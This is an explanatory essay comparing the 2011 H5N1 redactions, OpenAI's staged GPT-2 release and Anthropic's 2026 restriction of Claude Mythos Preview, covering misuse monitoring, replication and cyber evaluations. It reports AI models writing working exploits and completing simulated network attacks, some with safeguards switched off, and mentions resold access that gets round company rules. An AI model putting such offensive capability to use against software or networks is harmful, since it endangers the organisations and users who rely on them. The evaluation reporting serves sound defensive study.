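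A 2024 policy kept the phrase "responsibly communicated" and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order on biological research. In June, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) described for researchers how the agency would terminate or suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous in specified ways.

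The United States Government (2026) issued the current policy on 20 July 2026, replacing the 2024 one. It bans federal funding for experiments that make an agent spread more easily, infect new hosts or resist treatment, among other outcomes, if the consequences for society could be seriously harmful. Experiments that might have such an outcome first need approval from an independent review body. The H5N1 studies would have needed at least that approval, and might have been ineligible for funding.

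Its rules on publication are much weaker:

- Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures for this kind of research, and editors "could consider" giving it a stricter review than usual.
- If a journal asks authors to identify such work, they must describe the precautions they took and any limits on sharing information that came with their funding.
- Plans for reducing risk can include telling a journal about the research before submitting a manuscript.
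- Reviewers can count an information hazard among the harms that an experiment might cause.

The US government's policy on high-risk life sciences research does not require journals to redact papers. The official summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), states that the policy is not meant to stop researchers from publishing basic or applied research. The summary comes from ASPR, the part of the health department responsible for emergency preparedness. Research institutions must avoid releasing information that would compromise national security, but the policy does not make clear how far this applies to journal articles.

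Critics have focused on the funding ban. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports the American Society for Microbiology's argument that the broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. The details are also unsettled. In mid-November 2026, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still described affected NIH projects as paused until the agency set its own requirements.

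Outsiders learn less when the decision is moved to the funding stage. In 2011 the government paid for the experiments, saw the results and then tried to withhold part of them, so everyone learned that two particular findings worried it. When an agency refuses to fund an experiment, outsiders have no finding to guess at. They learn only that officials think the question is risky, and the policy already publicly lists the kinds of experiment officials fear.

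But experiments can have unexpected results. A federally funded scientist who finds that a project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. By then the result, and perhaps a draft paper, may already exist. The funding ban also doesn't cover work paid for by others, such as the research Fouchier continued with European Union money. In either case, an editor with a worrying manuscript would have to decide what to print, much as the editors of *Science* and *Nature* did in 2011.

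## What did holding back GPT-2 change?

By June 2024, anyone could train a GPT-2-class model from scratch for about $20, as Willison (2024) noted in *GPT-2 five years later*. In February 2019, though, a program that could write several coherent paragraphs was new, and OpenAI withheld it without any request from a government or a journal. OpenAI then released the model in steps over nine months and published what it had observed. The consequences are therefore easier to trace than those of the bird flu redactions, although OpenAI made most of the observations itself.

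### A milder announcement than the headlines

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued the story with a fictional biologist from the University of La Paz. OpenAI reported that the model wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but sometimes described fires burning under water.

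On 14 February OpenAI published its paper, the code for generating text and the smallest of four versions of the model, and withheld the rest. It called this "an experiment" and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It conceded that other researchers could reproduce the work, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what such models might do.

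The press described the danger more strongly than OpenAI did. Zhang (2019), in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, described a flurry of coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release", a phrase that does not appear in OpenAI's post. In November, HotHardware's *OpenAI's Dangerous Text-Generating AI Goes Live* still said that OpenAI had originally believed the model was "too dangerous", and left out OpenAI's doubts about its own decision.

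Fear of misuse was only part of the reason OpenAI held back GPT-2. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford dissertation, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, quotes a senior OpenAI employee who called the decision "also a symbolic thing". Staff wanted to change how laboratories publish before models became more dangerous. They also wanted to frame the subject before Google, which they expected to publish without any special caution. In January 2019, Google researchers had listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a similar model.

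### Four releases in nine months

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It introduced the term "staged release" in May, when it published the second model. The sizes below are in parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns.

| Date in 2019 | Largest version available to everyone | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% |
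| May | 355 million | 23% |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

Between releases, four outside research groups studied the larger versions under contract. They had to show OpenAI their manuscripts 30 days before submitting them anywhere, and OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

### Talk of misuse

OpenAI had warned that people might use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others or fill social media with abuse. To find out whether anyone was trying, its staff watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that they found people discussing misuse but no direct misuse. A few people had posted explicit plans. Those involved showed little understanding of machine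 learning, and the discussion had declined by the May release.

Solaiman and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, believed that media attention had caused the talk. If so, this was an attention hazard of the kind Bostrom described, because publicity about the danger gave people the idea. The damage seems to have been slight, since the people it attracted couldn't act on the idea. But the talk might also have faded because those people tried the small public model and found it useless for spam. Solaiman and colleagues gave no counts of the posts and had no similar model released without a warning for comparison.

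The monitoring was best at spotting the people least able to do harm. Well-funded groups, such as those working for governments, had the most means and motive to misuse GPT-2, but they seldom plan in public. Solaiman and colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. The public also had no full-sized model to misuse for most of this period, so finding little on the forums is weak evidence that a full release in February would have been harmless.

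One of the partner groups, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, tested what a determined extremist could do with GPT-2. The group trained the model further on texts from four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and it produced new propaganda that mostly kept to each ideology's arguments and vocabulary. GPT-2 could therefore do some of what OpenAI feared, although nobody had caught anyone using it this way.

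### Who rebuilt the model?

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The most public attempt came from Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich. In June he announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he had trained a model of the same size and would release it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He had spent about 200 hours on it, using computing power that Google gave him for free and that he later valued at about $43,000.

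Leahy told Shevlane that OpenAI had made GPT-2 "a myth", and that "you make something off limits, you make it more enticing". He thought the secrecy would put off established researchers but attract people like him, who saw themselves as hackers.

Leahy changed his mind within days. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, talked him through possible misuses, which worried him but didn't fully persuade him. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, told him that releasing this particular model would probably do little harm. The researcher argued that it was more important for laboratories to feel free to take their time with a model they were unsure about. Leahy agreed at once, because he didn't want to be known as the first person to break that norm.

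Leahy's model also turned out to be poor. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it scored 109.5 and the full GPT-2 scored 8.6, where lower is better. In his *Addendum* he admitted mistakes in evaluating the model and doubted that it was even as dangerous as the small version of GPT-2 OpenAI had released in February. By then people well outside AI research had joined the argument over whether he should release it, including on a Spanish website about pregnancy. They had no way to try the model, so they were judging its danger by its size and its connection with GPT-2.

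Two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did release their replica of GPT-2, on 22 August. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues wrote that two master's students with no experience of language modelling had managed it, so an "overwhelming number" of others could too. They estimated that one training run used about $50,000 of computing, which Google donated. Howard had published a similar estimate the day after OpenAI's announcement. According to Shevlane, the pair trained ten models, of which the first was the best, so the whole project used about $500,000 of free computing. On standard tests, their replica scored slightly below the full GPT-2 and above the 774-million-parameter version that OpenAI had released on 20 August.

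The Brown students had wanted to study GPT-2 itself, but the scientists who made it didn't answer their request for access, so they rebuilt it. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI found OpenAI's terms of access too narrow for their planned work, so they built their own model, Grover, in about two months. They trained it specifically to write fake news so that they could learn to detect it. People rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans. OpenAI's restrictions therefore helped produce a better fake-news generator than GPT-2, though Grover's makers held back its largest versions until September.

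That month the software company Salesforce openly released CTRL, a model slightly larger than GPT-2 and easier to steer. Shevlane calls the staged release a "partial success". He estimates that four to seven months passed before a malicious person could have downloaded anything comparable to the full model.

### Laboratories that copied the caution

Several laboratories could have undermined OpenAI's decision by releasing their own large models, but chose not to. Hugging Face, a company known for sharing its models freely, wrote in May that it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. AI21, an Israeli company, released only a version of its model as large as those already public. NVIDIA, which makes the chips used to train AI, built a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 and shared the code but not the trained model.

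Few of them seem to have acted out of fear. Someone at Hugging Face told Shevlane that releasing a larger model would have been unfair to OpenAI, whose work they had borrowed. AI21 thought people were exaggerating the risk of fake news but held back out of respect for colleagues who disagreed. An OpenAI employee said NVIDIA wanted to avoid bad publicity. Grover's lead developer, Rowan Zellers, wasn't worried about his model but didn't want to "rub people the wrong way".

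Four more groups withheld similar models, mostly in response to OpenAI's decision. Because they were deferring to OpenAI's original judgement, their caution added little independent evidence about the danger. An outsider could still reasonably have concluded that four more groups of experts had found the models dangerous.

### How convincing was the text?

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of the nonprofit Politiwatch, working as OpenAI's partners, measured how believable people found GPT-2's writing. In their first study, a person picked the better samples, and 72% of one group of readers judged the resulting articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles.

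The second study, reported in October 2019, removed the human editor. The three larger versions of GPT-2 each wrote 300 stories from the first sentence of a *Times* article about a seized North Korean ship, and a program stripped out stray advertisements. For each version, 200 people recruited online read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined these ratings into a score out of 10.

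| Version | Average credibility |
|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The difference between the two largest versions was small enough to be due to chance. More than three quarters of the gain between the smallest and largest of these versions came from moving up to the 774-million-parameter version, which OpenAI had already released in August. By this measure, the last few months of withholding protected very little, and OpenAI gave the result as a reason for publishing the full model. However, the full model's best stories scored somewhat higher, and a propagandist could select those.

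Kreps and McCain did not test whether secrecy made GPT-2 seem more capable, but one of their findings bears on what the publicity achieved. OpenAI had hoped that delay would give the public time to become more sceptical of what they read. Eight months after the headlines, some readers in the survey suspected fake news, and one noticed that a story mentioned two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea, but nobody suggested that a machine had written it. The survey didn't ask directly about machines, so a few readers may have wondered without mentioning it.

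Researchers disagreed about how large an advance GPT-2 was, partly because its improvement over earlier models varied widely between tests. On a set of Wikipedia articles, it lowered the record prediction error from 18.3 to 17.5, and one researcher joked on Twitter that a difference of 0.8 had made it dangerous. On LAMBADA, which requires following a longer passage, it lowered the record from 99 to 8.6 on the same measure.

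Withholding the model made such disagreements harder to settle. Zhang, who thought GPT-2's writing was too incoherent to misuse, had to correct his article after one of the model's creators pointed out that he had linked to the wrong page of samples. The correct samples were much closer in quality to OpenAI's hand-picked examples. If OpenAI had released the model, Zhang could have generated his own samples.

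Shevlane explains why so many researchers suspected hype. A capability has to be new and powerful to pose a new risk, and scientists also get credit for new and powerful capabilities. So OpenAI couldn't call GPT-2 unusually risky without appearing to claim a breakthrough, which annoyed researchers who saw the model as a larger version of existing ones.

### How much would have happened anyway?

The effect of holding back GPT-2 can't be measured directly, and it depends on what OpenAI would have done instead. If OpenAI had quietly published everything in February 2019, as was normal, anyone could have downloaded the full model that day. However many people the secrecy attracted, withholding the model delayed public access by about six months compared with a normal release, because even the replicas arrived later than that release would have.

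If OpenAI had said nothing about GPT-2, Leahy would have had no fabled model to reproduce and the Brown students no paper to follow. The announcement may well have brought forward the first public model of this size, but probably not by much. Google's researchers were already interested in generating long articles, and both Google and NVIDIA had a commercial reason to encourage large models because they wanted researchers to use their chips. When Google's team helped the Brown students, it asked them to release their model quietly because it didn't want to appear in the news for handing out dangerous computing power.

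Salesforce released CTRL, a model similar in size to GPT-2, in full, so the public reaction to it offers a rough comparison. But the release followed seven months of argument about GPT-2 and included a long discussion of ethics, so it can't show how people would have reacted to GPT-2 without a warning.

### Objections to the way OpenAI did it

Within two weeks of the announcement, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published the most detailed criticism. It objected to how OpenAI had withheld the model, but took no position on whether OpenAI was right to withhold it.

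OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model before other researchers could. Articles with headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" followed, and the experts who might have corrected them could not test the full model. The EFF also complained that OpenAI had published a list of general risks without a rigorous assessment of them. OpenAI's staff privately had similar worries, and in April a member of the policy team warned a colleague that they were "nowhere near where we need to be" in researching the risks well enough to make good decisions. Because the partner studies came later, OpenAI gathered most of its evidence after it had raised the alarm.

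OpenAI called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security for keeping a flaw secret until the software's maker has fixed it. The EFF answered that nobody could issue a patch for believable fake news, and that OpenAI had set no date for full release. Howard had used the same comparison to defend OpenAI, arguing that even a couple of months' warning would help people prepare.

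During the nine months it held back the full model, OpenAI developed a partial defence, a detector that caught about 95% of the model's text. It released the detector with the model and warned that it was not accurate enough to use alone. If 100 of every 10,000 posts on a website were machine-written, and the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, it would catch 95 of the machine-written posts and wrongly flag 495 written by people.

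Zhang objected to withholding itself. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as bombs, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing, which lose much of their power once everyone knows about them. He thought the best protection was to spread both the model and the knowledge of what it could do, after a short delay with a fixed end. But his argument also gives some support to OpenAI, because the refusal to publish probably made far more people aware of machine-written text than a routine release would have.

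The EFF's broadest worry was that other companies would treat OpenAI's decision as permission to publish less. Microsoft later withheld a model with 17 billion parameters, and Google withheld a chatbot. These decisions fit the EFF's warning, but OpenAI's supporters could count them as early signs of a responsible norm. Whether this was a good result depends on how dangerous the models were, which outsiders couldn't check.

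### Withholding as practice

OpenAI's defenders argued that withholding GPT-2 was useful practice, even if the model wasn't very dangerous. Zelikman (2019), in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, called GPT-2 a "good toy example" and predicted that someone would replicate it within months. He still supported OpenAI's decision because researchers needed to work out their expectations on a case with low stakes before they faced a harder one. Clark made the same argument to MIT Technology Review, saying that the field would need many historical examples of handling risky research and had none of its own. OpenAI acted on this reasoning in November, when it completed its planned sequence of releases, although larger models were already public, to give others a "test case" of the whole process.

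This is a good reason to rehearse, but when a laboratory withholds a fairly harmless model for practice, withholding becomes weaker evidence of danger, just as it does when a laboratory withholds research to protect a patent. OpenAI had said publicly that it was experimenting, but most people learned of the decision from headlines that presented the rehearsal as an emergency.

OpenAI staged a release again with CLIP, a 2021 model that matches images with captions, and found that people were using it to help generate pictures, a use that had not been high on its staff's list of concerns. But it kept GPT-3, the direct successor to GPT-2, on its own computers and let outsiders use it through an online interface, with no final stage at which everyone could download it. GPT-3 also cost at least ten times as much to train as GPT-2, so a student with a free computing allocation from Google could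 not have reproduced it.

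## Was restricting Claude Mythos Preview a warning, a sales pitch or both?

Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark helped write OpenAI's 2019 post about GPT-2 and later co-founded Anthropic, which announced on 7 April 2026 that it too would keep a model from the public. Claude Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, but Anthropic withheld it because it was skilled at finding security flaws and writing exploits, which are working attacks that use those flaws. Outsiders could check this danger more easily than GPT-2's, because a software maker can test whether a reported flaw is real.

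### Who got the model

Anthropic shared the model through its Project Glasswing programme. The launch partners were the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the network equipment maker Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase, Apple, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software.

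Anthropic offered these organisations up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) that the model read and $125 for every million it wrote.

Anthropic argued that other developers, some of whom might not be careful, would soon build similar models, and that a head start would let defenders repair the most important software first. It didn't plan to release Mythos Preview, but it hoped to release other models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It would try those safeguards first on a less capable model. The announcement never called Mythos Preview "too dangerous to release", although headlines soon did.

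Anthropic's security team compared the arrival of capable language models to that of fuzzers, programs that feed random data into software until something crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they also became a standard tool of defence. The team expected language models to eventually help defenders more than attackers too, after a dangerous period in which attackers might benefit more if laboratories released models carelessly.

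### What Anthropic published as evidence

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then. The table also includes scores on CyberGym, a public benchmark, from The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws in real software (CyberGym) | 66.6% | 83.1% |
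| Working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser, in several hundred attempts | 2 | 181 |
| Complete takeovers of fully patched open-source programs, from about 7,000 starting points | 0 | 10 |

The gap was much wider for writing exploits than for finding or reproducing flaws. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) later confirmed that this had concerned Anthropic most. Its engineers had also found that people with no security training could ask for an exploit in the evening and have a working one by morning.

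Anthropic described a few flaws that the software's maintainers had already patched. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The search that found it took 1,000 runs and cost under $20,000. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years. Automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. Carlini and colleagues did not consider that flaw critical.

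Anthropic's largest claim was that the model had found thousands of other serious flaws. Maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the model's discoveries, so Anthropic kept the rest secret and conceded that this made some of its claims hard to verify. Contractors had checked 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic extrapolated from that sample.

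### Why sceptics saw a sales pitch

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, pointed out that Anthropic had given no false-positive rate, meaning how often the model reported a flaw that wasn't there. It had not compared the model with existing automated security tools either. The FFmpeg flaw was only one case in which the model did better than such tools. Khlaaf added that withholding the model let Anthropic look responsible while preventing experts from checking its claims.

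The false-positive rate matters because a model can find every real flaw by reporting everything. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* called the published examples a "highlight reel" and noted that similar models that detect nearly every real flaw also report plausible ones in correct code. Sorting through the false alarms takes the skilled people the model was supposed to replace. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* complained that the 244-page system card, Anthropic's main technical document on the model, contained no count of new flaws.

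Newport argued in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that the ability to find and exploit software flaws wasn't new. In 2024, researchers had found that GPT-4 could exploit 87% of the known flaws they gave it. Opus 4.6 had already found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. In March 2026, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues reported in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* that the model had also found 22 in Firefox within two weeks. Newport regarded the rise from 66.6% to 83.1% on CyberGym as solid, ordinary progress. He also cited a security researcher who noticed that the Firefox attack worked only with some common protections switched off.

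Newport gave most weight to experiments in which small, cheap models seemed to find the same flaws. The security company Aisle tested eight models on a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had advertised, and all eight found it. But Aisle had shown them the faulty code directly, often with hints, whereas Mythos Preview had started from the whole program. Aisle described its results as an upper limit on what the small models could do alone. A reader pointed out that a second replication Newport listed, from the head of Hugging Face, was Aisle's experiment.

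In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus described a routine of "Scare, hype, release." He wrote that OpenAI had followed it with GPT-2 and that some of the same people repeated it at Anthropic. In his account, the company warned of a dangerous model and held hushed meetings in Washington, its valuation rose, and two months later it sold a model of the same kind.

Restricting access to a model can have commercial value even if every technical claim about it is true. Mythos Preview's first customers included some of the world's largest software buyers. The free credits cost Anthropic only the computing needed to run the model, and gave partners time to build it into their work before paying for it.

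### Why others thought the caution was justified

The software developer Simon Willison partly agreed with the sceptics. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but he expected that this time the caution was warranted. He checked one claim himself and found that OpenBSD had published a fix on 25 March and that the surrounding code was indeed about 27 years old.

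Willison also quoted maintainers who had no stake in Anthropic's success. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps run the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used on most servers, said the AI-written security reports he received had been obviously wrong until about a month earlier, when they suddenly became good. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, said he was spending hours a day on such reports.

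But both men were describing AI-written reports in general, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Their experience shows that AI had become useful for finding flaws, but it also supports Newport, because people could already use the models involved.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. On separate expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

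Mythos Preview succeeded three times, but ten attempts is a small sample. If it and Opus 4.6 were equally good, Mythos Preview would still have got all three of their combined successes in 20 attempts about 11% of the time by luck. A month later AISI tested a newer version, which completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version also solved a second simulated network that the first version had failed to solve, and that it outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

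AISI's test networks had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

The public heard a much stronger claim. In *The New York Times*, Thomas Friedman wrote that if the model became widely available, every criminal and terrorist group could hack any major infrastructure. The people Newport talked to who were frightened by the column tended to believe that AI had only just learned to find and exploit flaws. Friedman called Anthropic's decision not to release the model a "terrifying warning sign", so he, at least, treated the withholding itself as evidence of danger.

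### Three disputes in one

Marcus concludes from what Anthropic gained that the danger was exaggerated, while Willison concludes from the model's real capability that restricting it was right. Neither conclusion necessarily follows. A company can profit from a true warning, and restricting a real capability may not reduce harm, because attackers may have other tools. A restriction might also reduce harm even when the company has overstated the danger, if the alarm gets people to fix their software. It is therefore worth asking separately whether the capability was real, whether the restriction protected anyone, and whether the announcement served Anthropic.

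### Was the capability real?

On 22 May, six weeks after the announcement, Anthropic published the figure Khlaaf had asked for. Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of them. For every 100 serious flaws the model had reported:

- about 62 were real and as serious as it had rated them
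- about 28 were real but less serious
- about 9 were not real.

By then reviewers had confirmed 1,094 serious flaws in open-source code, so the April claim of "thousands" had been an extrapolation, though not a wild one. Anthropic's partners said they had found more than 10,000 others in their own software, which outsiders can't check. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, about 12 times as many as Opus 4.6 had found in the browser earlier in the year. The comparison wasn't controlled, and some of the increase may have come from Mozilla searching harder the second time.

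Maintainers rated the flaws as less serious than Claude did. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings for flaws that both had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Part of this gap arises because Anthropic gave priority to reporting the flaws that looked most serious, which disproportionately selected those that Claude had rated too high.

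Stenberg's experience with curl was worse. In May, only one of five flaws that Anthropic had presented as confirmed turned out to be a real vulnerability, and its severity was low. In November he reviewed 34 later reports from Anthropic. He rejected 19, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to decide on nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

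Anthropic nevertheless reported a true-positive rate of 94.2% that month. The rate covers only the 17% of findings that outside firms had reviewed, and it includes real flaws that a maintainer sees no reason to fix. A maintainer who asks whether a bug is a security problem for users will reject more reports than a firm that asks whether the bug exists.

The capability was real, and Mythos Preview outperformed the other models of April 2026 in independent tests. Newport was right that finding flaws was an established skill, but he mostly left out exploit-writing, where Anthropic's own tests showed the largest jump. On CyberGym, the new model failed about half as often as the old one, although the result looks modest. The tests did not support Friedman's fear that any criminal could soon hack any infrastructure.

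### Did the restriction protect anyone?

Anthropic wrote on 22 May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. Eighteen days later, it released one to the public, Claude Fable 5. According to mythos.one, an unofficial website, Fable 5 passed high-risk requests to an older, weaker model, and a version called Mythos 5 lifted some of those limits for trusted partners. Anthropic reported that its tests suggested the safeguards against hacking were "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break.

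Anthropic may have moved this quickly because the safeguards were nearly ready in May, when it wrote that it expected a general release "in the near future", or because competition had made it less strict. Outsiders could not easily tell which, because in April Anthropic hadn't published a standard that the safeguards would have to meet. The documentation for the new models didn't make this clear either. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Anthropic had added a background security measure that weakened the model on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users, though it found similar gaps in documents from OpenAI and Google.

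Since June, Anthropic has relied on safeguards and vetting more than on withholding. In October it replaced its scheme for security professionals with three tiers of access, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them.

The head start therefore lasted nine weeks. It could reduce harm only if defenders used it to fix flaws before attackers could find them, and fixing turned out to be much slower than finding. By 22 May Anthropic had told open-source maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. Each patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for all its models' findings in open-source software up to 2 November:

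| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Reported by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Sent to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers received 3,225 reports without an outside review, more than half of all those sent, in some cases because they had asked for everything. Anthropic meanwhile found a way to send out more reports. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), it offered free scans to any project that wanted them and admitted that human checking was still the bottleneck.

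#### How many flaws did maintainers fix?

VulnCheck, where Garrity works, counted only 217 fixes and called that a "staggering failure". *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeated the number. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) found that the two counts differed because VulnCheck had used the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the dashboard's 629 included every flaw for which a maintainer had released a patch. Cornelißen also noted that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its review with an advertisement for its own products.

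The two counts differ in how fast they grew as well as in their totals. By VulnCheck's figures, maintainers fixed just 15 more flaws between early September and early November. The dashboard total rose from 421 to 629 over the same eight weeks, or about 26 a week. Even at the faster rate, maintainers would need more than three years to patch the 4,458 flaws they knew about but had not fixed.

These numbers leave out the fixes that Microsoft, Cisco and other partners made quietly in their own products, which may have been Project Glasswing's greatest benefit. The head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November that major companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than 1,000 in a month. Epoch AI, a research group that tracked serious flaws disclosed by 21 large organisations, thought that easier discovery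 had almost certainly caused some of the 2026 increase. But many AI models can now find flaws, so Mythos Preview was responsible for only part of this effect, and the size of that part is unknown.

VulnCheck identified 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic had discovered and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. Garrity took this as a sign that the danger was overstated. But exploitation would also be rare if maintainers had fixed the flaws in time, so we can't tell from this count whether the danger was overstated or the defence succeeded.

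#### What attackers did in the autumn

In May, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quoted a former FBI official as saying that criminals had "gotten really good without AI". For months the predicted wave of attacks did not come. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that, as late as 3 November, British officials saw many more flaws being discovered but no matching rise in exploitation.

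Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency said attackers had combined automated hacking frameworks, which security testers had designed for defence, with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

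Anthropic's general warning therefore came true within eight months, though not quite as described. Anthropic had feared that powerful models would uncover unknown flaws, but attackers instead used weaker tools to exploit flaws that organisations had left unrepaired. Withholding Mythos Preview could not limit access to open models that anyone could download. The illegal resellers are a different problem, because they can sell access to a model that a company has released only under its own rules.

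The restriction could still have been useful. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview without safeguards in April, attackers would have had a strong exploit-writer as well as the cheap tools, and the rise might have come sooner and been worse, though nobody can measure attacks that didn't happen. Anthropic could also have said nothing and released the model in June with the same safeguards. Compared with that, the benefit of Project Glasswing was whatever its partners fixed in those nine weeks, plus whatever other people fixed because of the alarm.

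#### The test results of December

On 1 December AISI published results from Zero Energy, a harder simulated network with stronger security and no entry route planted by its designers. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

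AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do. The network also had no active defenders. Still, in April the best model had beaten a small, weakly defended network in three of ten attempts. In response, the NCSC told organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI had changed their risks.

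Anthropic correctly predicted in April that such abilities would not stay rare for long. When another company's models are far more capable within eight months, withholding one model can delay the danger only briefly, and the result depends on how quickly defenders use the time.

### What Anthropic gained and gave up

The announcement brought Anthropic much attention. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called it a "fantastic PR move" and complained that the press had turned the company's claims into common wisdom. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's tests, although those measured whole attacks more than the discovery of flaws. Anthropic also gained close contact with the US government, parts of which wanted access.

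It is harder to show that the warning made the company richer. Marcus notes that Anthropic's valuation rose afterwards, but investors could have been responding to a better model. The model had improved at more than hacking. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of ordinary programming, it scored 93.9%, against 80.8% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic therefore gave up nine weeks of sales to programmers and other customers who had no interest in security. Outsiders don't know how large that loss was, or whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve those customers.

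The decision to withhold was therefore weak evidence of danger by itself, because a company with a harmless but impressive model might also have given up nine weeks of sales for this much publicity. Observers had better reasons to believe Anthropic, including AISI's tests, Mozilla's fixes and the flaws maintainers confirmed. All of these came from letting outsiders use the model or see what it found.

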